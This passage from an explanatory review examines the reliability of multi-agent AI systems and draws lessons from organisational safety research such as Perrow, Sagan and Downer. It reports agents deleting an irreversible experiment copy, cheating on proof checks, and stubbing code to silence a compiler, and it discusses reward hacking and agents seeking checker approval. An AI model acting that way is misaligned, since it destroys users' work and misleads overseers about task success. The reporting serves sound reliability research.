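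Early checks are hard to do well. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a complete record. At best, a model found it in 27% of software engineering runs and 32% of computer-use runs. A small model the researchers trained for the job did better. When it chose among several attempts at each task, the success rate on one set of command-line tasks rose from 82% to 90%, although the extra attempts also cost money.

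### Before actions that nobody can undo

Ro and colleagues save time by letting the next steps run while a check is in progress. If the check fails, the system discards those steps and returns to the last approved result. This works for drafts and calculations, but not for a payment or an email to a customer.

*Locating Hidden Failures* describes a run in which an agent deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to free disk space. The test still scored the task as solved. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions in their records, of which 75% were irreversible and none was necessary for the task.

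In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) give three conditions for fully undoing an action: a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent or its user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes and put 115 in the least reversible one. These labels are uncertain, because when one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, only 75 ratings matched, and most of the others put the tool in a less reversible class. Even restoring a file can do damage if a colleague has edited it since, because the old copy overwrites those edits.

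Agents seem to take irreversible actions much less often than the number of tools that allow them suggests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026 and classified 0.8% as irreversible. A Claude model classified each call on its own, so it could not account for how several harmless-looking actions might add up. If the figure is roughly right, about 8 in every 1,000 actions are irreversible. At $2.50 per check, checking only those would cost about $20, while checking all 1,000 would cost $2,500. The savings would pay for much more careful checks of the few actions that need them.

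Simple programs can also check a command before it runs. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, describes one that caught 95.8% of invalid shell commands but also rejected 10% of valid ones. Two of its tests, which checked a command's syntax and whether the program it named existed, caught half of the errors without rejecting any valid command. But a valid command can still do harm, for example by deleting the wrong folder. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, a search for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of the unsafe actions, and only reading the whole record revealed them.

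Requiring a person to approve risky actions can interrupt them often, even during harmless work. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs and found that their system would have requested approval about 1.6 times per run, almost exactly as often as a simple rule that requires approval before every change. The system would also have requested approval before the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace, compared with 18 for the simple rule, but the difference depended entirely on treating web browsing as a possible way to leak data.

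### What a fair test compares

The hazard-code study and Shu's panel both show why a redundant group should have to beat its best member. Comparing it with the average member mostly shows that the vote can outweigh a bad model, which the designer could remove instead. The designer should choose the best model on one set of tasks and compare it with the group on another, because a model that won by luck will look better than it is on the first set.

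A fair test also needs a single agent with the group's total budget, since a group may win just because it does more work. When *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* gave both sides the same number of reasoning tokens, single agents matched or beat groups on questions that require connecting several facts. Groups can still win with a similar budget. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) uses AI checkers to find defects in artificial websites on which other agents practise. Compared with a single checker using nearly the same number of tokens, coordinated checkers raised the share of practice tasks that could be completed from 70.4% to 87.4%. They directed each follow-up check to the kinds of defect that a repair was most likely to affect.

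The test tasks should match the mix of tasks the system will handle in use, or the designer should weight the results to match that mix. Krishnamaneni and Kurni also recommend using the same tools and models on both sides of the comparison and recording time and tokens, including those used in failed attempts and retries.

Showing that a check works takes more tasks than many of these studies used. A designer needs about 500 tasks with the check and 500 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 4% to 1.2% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a further fall from 1.2% to 0.36% takes about 1,700 of each. It's cheaper to run the new check on work that has already passed the existing ones, without acting on its verdicts. People can then judge everything it rejects and a random sample of what it accepts, to estimate how many of the remaining errors it catches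 and how much correct work it would reject. Planting 100 known errors would measure a 70% catch rate to within about nine percentage points, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

The results should also include failures that occur outside the agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* searched a public collection of failed runs and found that 26 of 58 runs from one system had ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinator. In 25 of them, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In the collection, 21 of those failures were labeled as the fault of an agent other than the coordinator. A designer who trusted the labels might add another check on the web-searching agent instead of repairing the program.

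## Which principles of organisational reliability carry over

Airlines, navies and government departments also have to choose between adding a safeguard and repairing whatever failed, and researchers have studied their choices since the 1960s. The findings may be relevant to groups of agents, since people also reason imperfectly and see only part of what is going on. But people get tired, remember past accidents and worry about their jobs, so a safeguard that works on a ship may do little in a group of agents.

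### In defence of duplication

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) against reformers of public administration who treated duplication as waste and wanted to close one of any two agencies that did the same job. The paper describes a flight on which something went wrong with the rudder. The pilot landed safely without needing a spare rudder, because other parts of the aircraft could do enough of the rudder's job. Landau remarks that "a commercial airliner is a very redundant system", which makes it both reliable and adaptable. By the same reasoning, a government whose agencies overlap can keep working when one of them fails.

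Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied US Navy aircraft carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*. Earlier studies had generally concluded that most organisations running hazardous technology under time pressure would eventually fail spectacularly, yet carriers landed jets day and night with few accidents. A carrier is formally a steep hierarchy, but the researchers found it surprisingly flexible in its daily work. Nearly everyone who helps to land a plane takes part in a constant exchange of messages over several channels, and experienced sailors listen for anything that sounds wrong.

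Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed such research into five principles, which Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) restate in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*. Most of the failures in the last column come from *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of redundancy in aviation.

| Principle | What people do | What happened without it |
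|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | A sailor who loses a tool on deck reports it, even if flying has to stop until someone finds it | NASA kept launching shuttles although it knew that the boosters' seals were faulty |
| Reluctance to simplify | Crews look for a second explanation before they dismiss an odd reading | Airlines taught pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure as an instrument fault, until volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747 in 1982 |
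| Sensitivity to operations | Crews keep watching the main task while they deal with a problem | In 1972 a crew busy with a landing-gear light did not notice that the autopilot was off, and flew into the Everglades |
| Commitment to resilience | Crews practise containing and repairing failures | No crew had trained for the loss of all three hydraulic systems that struck a DC-10 in 1989 |
| Deference to expertise | The lowest-ranking sailor on deck can stop flight operations | Managers overruled the engineers who wanted to postpone Challenger's launch |

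### Safeguards that cause accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system affect each other in ways that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that each failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

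Every safeguard adds parts, which can make a system harder to understand. Perrow thought the Space Shuttle's many backups had made its behaviour unpredictable even to its designers. Downer adds that backups need a part to switch to them at the right time, and that this part can also fail. Giving it a backup creates the need for another part to switch between the two, so the system still depends on at least one part that has no backup.

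In a group of agents, that part is usually the program that collects the answers. VIVA LA VIDA had checkers from three companies, but its program recorded ten technical failures as rejections, so the system could not have accepted a correct proof in those cases. A designer should probably test this program before adding a fourth checker.

### Three ways to backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the facilities less secure, through failures with a common cause, shirking and greater risk-taking.

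A common cause is one event that disables several safeguards at once. The DC-10 that crashed in 1989 had three hydraulic systems with separate pumps and power sources, but when the tail engine exploded, its fragments cut all three. Extra parts can also be the common cause. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. The chance of disaster is 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of losing all power. Boeing used the same argument, with much smaller probabilities, to defend giving its 777 two engines.

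Adding a tenth agent to a group that shares files makes it more likely that one of them finishes the job, but also more likely that one deletes a file the others need. A designer can limit this risk by giving most agents read-only access to the shared files, much as aircraft makers put engines in casings that contain the fragments of a failed engine.

Shirking means putting in less effort because you expect others to do the work. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because someone installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects that the mistake got through partly because there were so many reviewers. This is a guess, because nobody knows whether ten reviewers would have found it.

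Sagan illustrated shirking with a lone guard who is 75% effective and a loss of 15 percentage points in everyone's effectiveness for each guard added. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that no public data support these figures, and tries milder assumptions in which each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. If one effective guard is enough, n guards who are each effective with probability e succeed with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n:

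| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | almost 100% |

Under Sagan's assumption about shirking, two guards are best and six are useless, but under the mildest assumption shirking hardly matters. Bunn considers Sagan's assumption implausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and their managers would presumably have noticed if six guards were useless. Guards may also try harder in a larger force, because guards in a small one are likely to run away if they expect to lose a fight.

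Theory can show only that shirking might be serious. *Redundancy and Reliability* proves in a simple model that shirking can make a more redundant system less reliable. *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation of Sagan's argument, found that shirking wasted guards and made common causes of failure worse, but that security fell as the force grew only when there was a common cause, in this case guards working for the attackers.

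The remaining danger is that people take more risks because they trust the safeguard. Each critical joint in the shuttle's boosters had a second rubber seal behind the first. NASA knew the seals gave trouble, but no failure had ever got past both. Downer suggests that confidence in the second seal helps explain why NASA launched Challenger. People who run groups of agents could make the same mistake, for example by dropping a test suite because three agents now review the code. The system could then become less reliable even if the agents were as careful as before.

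Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, note that a second component generally still lowers the chance of failure, though by less than it would if the failures were independent.

### What a good safety record proves

The two schools disagree about whether good organisation can prevent accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems. Both views are hard to refute, because an optimist can blame a carrier's accident on a crew that had stopped following the principles, and a pessimist can say that a carrier without accidents has been lucky so far.

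Sagan tried to settle the matter in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying the control of American nuclear weapons. The optimists' case should be strongest there, because nobody has a better reason to avoid an accident. There had been no accidental war, but Sagan found many close calls. In some of them, according to Downer, false signals from safety devices and backup systems had nearly started a war. An optimist could still answer that something stopped each incident in time.

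Another weakness of the research on carriers is that it looked at organisations chosen for their success. If organisations that fail have the same habits, the habits do not explain the success. *Organizing for Reliability* describes a gun drill with a step nobody could explain, until a First World War veteran recognised it as holding the horses. Successful organisations probably keep some useless steps like this, which an observer could easily mistake for causes of their safety. The original researchers also studied particular units, such as the flight deck, which may not be typical of the whole ship.

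Comparing failures with successes is more informative. Vaughan (2024) draws on studies of both NASA, which lost Challenger, and air traffic control, which mostly works. In *HRO 15a Beyond Weick and Sutcliffe*, Soule, who has worked on the nuclear propulsion plants of carriers, questions the framework itself, asking whether five principles are too many, too few or too general. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that research on military accidents has been preoccupied with the debate between the two schools, and traces several accidents to decisions that officials and contractors made while developing the software, long before a crew used it. Failures in groups of agents may also originate in design, since designers decide what each agent sees and what counts as approval.

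### How agents differ from employees

The most important difference from human organisations is that agents are often copies of one another. If each of 20 guards independently has a 1% chance of secretly working for an attacker, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them does, but the rest can still resist. If 20 agents run on one model, and that model has a 1% chance of containing a flaw an attacker can use, trouble is much less likely, but all 20 would fail together. The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost this way in 1996, when its guidance computer and the identical backup each received a number too large for their software and shut down within milliseconds of each other.

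Copies of an agent are also cheap, and the hundredth is as capable as the first. Bunn warns that a facility that needs more guards quickly may overwork the ones it has or hire people with less training and weaker background checks. A designer who adds agents has neither problem, but can run short of agents that make different mistakes.

Human memory can help or harm reliability. A sailor who saw a loose tool wreck an engine will look for loose tools for years, while an agent may start its next task knowing nothing about the last. But a long run of luck can also make people careless, and an agent without memory cannot grow complacent from one task to the next. It can still grow complacent within a task, as some of the DeepMind agents did when they began to cheat after seeing fake proofs go unpunished. Agents can also keep obsolete habits if nobody removes them from the instructions.

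Employees also care about pay, promotion and reputation. Ting models government agencies that choose how hard to work and may want a different result from the official who oversees them. An AI agent has no career, so the prospect of dismissal or promotion may not affect it. It does have tendencies from training, and if training rewarded it for getting a weak checker's approval, it may put approval ahead of doing the work well.

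Finally, a designer can isolate an agent, change one sentence in its instructions and run it thousands of times, which nobody can do with a ship's crew. Bunn proposes studying guards in exercises with mock attackers and harmless weapons, but the guards know when they are in an exercise, so any shirking may not show up.

Testing also has limits. If an agent completes 3,000 tasks without a failure, its failure rate on tasks of that kind is probably below 1 in 1,000, but this is weak evidence about situations the tests left out. Aviation regulators want proof that critical parts fail at most once in a billion hours, which no laboratory can provide. According to Downer, the regulators rely more on the records of earlier aircraft and require new aircraft to resemble them closely. AI companies replace their models too quickly to build up such records.

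### Do agents leave the checking to others?

Agents gain nothing by saving effort, so they might not shirk. But they learned from human writing, much of which describes second reviewers who skim, and this could make them less careful. Training that favours short answers could have a similar effect. In the experiments by Kohli and by Lu and colleagues, each checker received only the material it had to judge, so the results cannot show whether a checker is less careful when it knows there are other checkers.

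A simple test would be to plant errors in some documents and give them to the same agent with different instructions. One version would say that the agent is the only checker, and another that two more agents will check the work afterwards. If the agent normally finds 70% of the errors, about 360 errors under each instruction would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60%. A third version could say that two agents have already approved the work, to test whether the agent follows the others' opinion, which is a separate problem from shirking. Until a designer has run such a test, it seems sensible not to tell checkers about each other, since they don't need to know.

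### The principles one by one

| Principle | What changes for agents | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review | The reviewer needs different evidence or a different method, because a new copy shares old errors | Carries over, changed |
| Read-back | The sender must still be running and have the relevant context | Lacks direct evidence |
| Reporting near misses | Reports go to people who can repair the system, and not into other agents' contexts | Carries over, changed |
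| Deference to expertise | Measured accuracy takes the place of rank, reputation and confidence | Carries over, changed |
| Slack | Spare tokens and room in the context take the place of rested staff | Lacks direct evidence |
| Loose coupling | Limits on permissions and saved states contain the damage | Carries over where work can be divided |

Independent review has the best support. In the Bun rewrite, a reviewer with a fresh context caught a serious bug. But separate contexts guarantee less independence than separate people, because models share many errors. Airlines face a milder version of this problem, since the same staff can repeat a mistake on every engine. Before a twin-engined plane may cross a wide ocean, different people have to do the same maintenance job on each engine. Downer describes a plane whose three engines all failed because the same staff had refitted their oil lines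 without the seals.

Railway workers in Japan point at signals and call them out, which serves much the same purpose as read-back. The evidence that read-back helps AI agents is indirect. Restating scattered instructions in one place helped some models, and complete handoffs stopped agents from taking forbidden actions, but neither experiment had a receiver repeat the task to a sender who could correct it.

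People can easily draw the wrong lesson from a near miss, a failure that did no harm. *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) describes an experiment in which people who had narrowly escaped flood damage bought less flood insurance than people who had not. Experts in risk analysis and natural disasters did the same. Agents may react even worse, since some of Vaid's agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as rejected. A designer should therefore send reports of near misses to somebody who will act on them quickly. The DeepMind agents did file a bug report, but nobody read it in time.

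Deference to expertise requires knowing who the expert is. Sailors know who has spent ten years on the flight deck, but an agent's confidence is weak evidence of its ability. Its accuracy on earlier tasks of the same kind is better evidence, and designers can measure it. Kim and colleagues' results on web research fit the principle, since strong workers mattered more than a strong coordinator, but the study did not test whether a coordinator should defer to a worker who objects. In the meantime, a designer can let any agent pause an irreversible action, just as any sailor can stop flight operations, without letting every agent give orders.

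Slack is spare capacity that an organisation can use when something goes wrong. Navy navigators, for example, have workloads light enough to watch and help each other. The fixed token budget in Kim and colleagues' study left the groups almost no slack, but the study did not vary the budget, so it did not measure how much slack would have helped. An agent with a full context has no room to deal with an unexpected problem, and leaving too much context unused isn't a danger.

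Perrow's account implies that a designer should loosen the coupling between agents, so that one failure does not immediately cause the next. Aircraft makers, for example, run the entertainment system and the flight controls on different computers. A group of agents can work from saved versions, keep payments separate from drafts and hold a result until a checker has approved it. These measures slow the work and add handoffs, so they are poorly suited to tasks like the Minecraft ones, where every step depends on the last.

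Norman also warns that conscientious workers get round a safeguard when it stops them from finishing their work, for example by propping open locked doors with waste baskets. The Bun agents behaved similarly when they used empty stand-ins to silence the compiler. Designers may therefore learn more about workarounds than about errors from a safeguard that blocks a lot of good work.

### Principles adapted to machines

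Xian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about copying human organisations. Agents have no human upbringing and do not consistently keep to an assigned role in long conversations, so a group of them "cannot simply adopt the structure of the human organization it aims to emulate". They propose principles that suit machines, and judge a principle by whether it raises a system's expected performance over a set of tasks above that achieved with a baseline principle.

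They also sketch how coding agents could follow Weick and Sutcliffe's five principles:

- For preoccupation with failure, training would give the highest reward when the whole program runs, and little or none for single steps.
- For reluctance to simplify, an agent would have to run a change before committing it.
- For sensitivity to operations, several agents would examine critical code, for instance in a debate.
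- For resilience, a separate agent would find and repair bugs.
- For deference to expertise, a subordinate agent could refuse an unsafe order, or one it lacks the tools to carry out, and negotiate with the agent in charge.

Xian and colleagues have not tested this design, and the evidence for its parts is uneven. There is good support for running code and having a separate checker review it, but debate often adds little to a plain vote. Rewarding only the final result could encourage reward hacking, since a program can run without errors and still do the wrong thing. The right to refuse is closer to what sailors have, but Xian and colleagues do not say who decides when the negotiation fails.

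### A team of rivals

The strongest claim that human principles carry over comes from Isotopes AI, a company that sells a system built on them. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, in which more than 50 specialised agents analyse financial data. The agents are rivals in that their aims conflict: the planner's is completeness, the executor's is practicality and the critic's is correctness.

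The planner writes down the criteria for success before work begins, and the user has to approve the plan. Other agents then write code to carry it out. Critics running on models from a different company judge the results, and each can veto work within its own field. Rejected work goes back to the team, and if the team keeps failing, the user has to help change the plan. In one task, a critic found that the code had failed to extract invoice numbers from healthcare bills, and the coding agents needed four attempts to get it right. The agents see summaries of the data while the raw figures stay in a separate program. This keeps their contexts short, but a critic can miss anything a summary leaves out.

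Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report a success rate of 92.1% in 522 sessions with customers. This is how those sessions ended:

| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Critics approved the first attempt | 130 |
| Approved after objections from the code critic | 337 |
| Approved after objections from the chart critic | 7 |
| Approved after objections from the final critic | 7 |
| User rejected the result | 41 |

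The 92.1% is therefore the share of sessions in which the user did not reject the result. A session counts as a success even if the user overlooked a wrong total. The paper also reports a "base error rate" of 75%, based on the 392 sessions in which a critic objected or the user rejected the result. But some of the objections may have been false rejects, which Vijayaraghavan and colleagues say they could not measure. Many others concerned faulty code, and an agent working alone would probably have noticed some of those faults when the code failed to run.

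The paper supports treating the critics as independent layers with a calculation. Multiplying 75% by the share of errors that escaped each layer gives 7.8%, close to the 7.9% of sessions that users rejected. But each share counts only the sessions that escaped the previous layer, so the product must equal the final share, apart from rounding, however strongly the critics' errors are correlated. The code and chart critics also examine different things, so they divide the checking and provide little redundancy.

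In the 392 sessions, retries accounted for 38.6% of spending, so they added 63% to the cost of the first attempts.

A more informative test compared the team directly with a single agent on a task with a known answer, matching nine invoices to a list of expenses. The team was right in 18 of 20 trials and the single agent in 6 of 10, but with so few trials, a gap of this size could be due to chance. The single agent was as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The team took 4.2 minutes, compared with one or two for the single agent. When Vijayaraghavan and colleagues asked the single agent to verify five of its correct answers, it changed three of them to wrong ones. They did not give it the team's budget or let it vote among several attempts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of organisation from the effect of doing more work.
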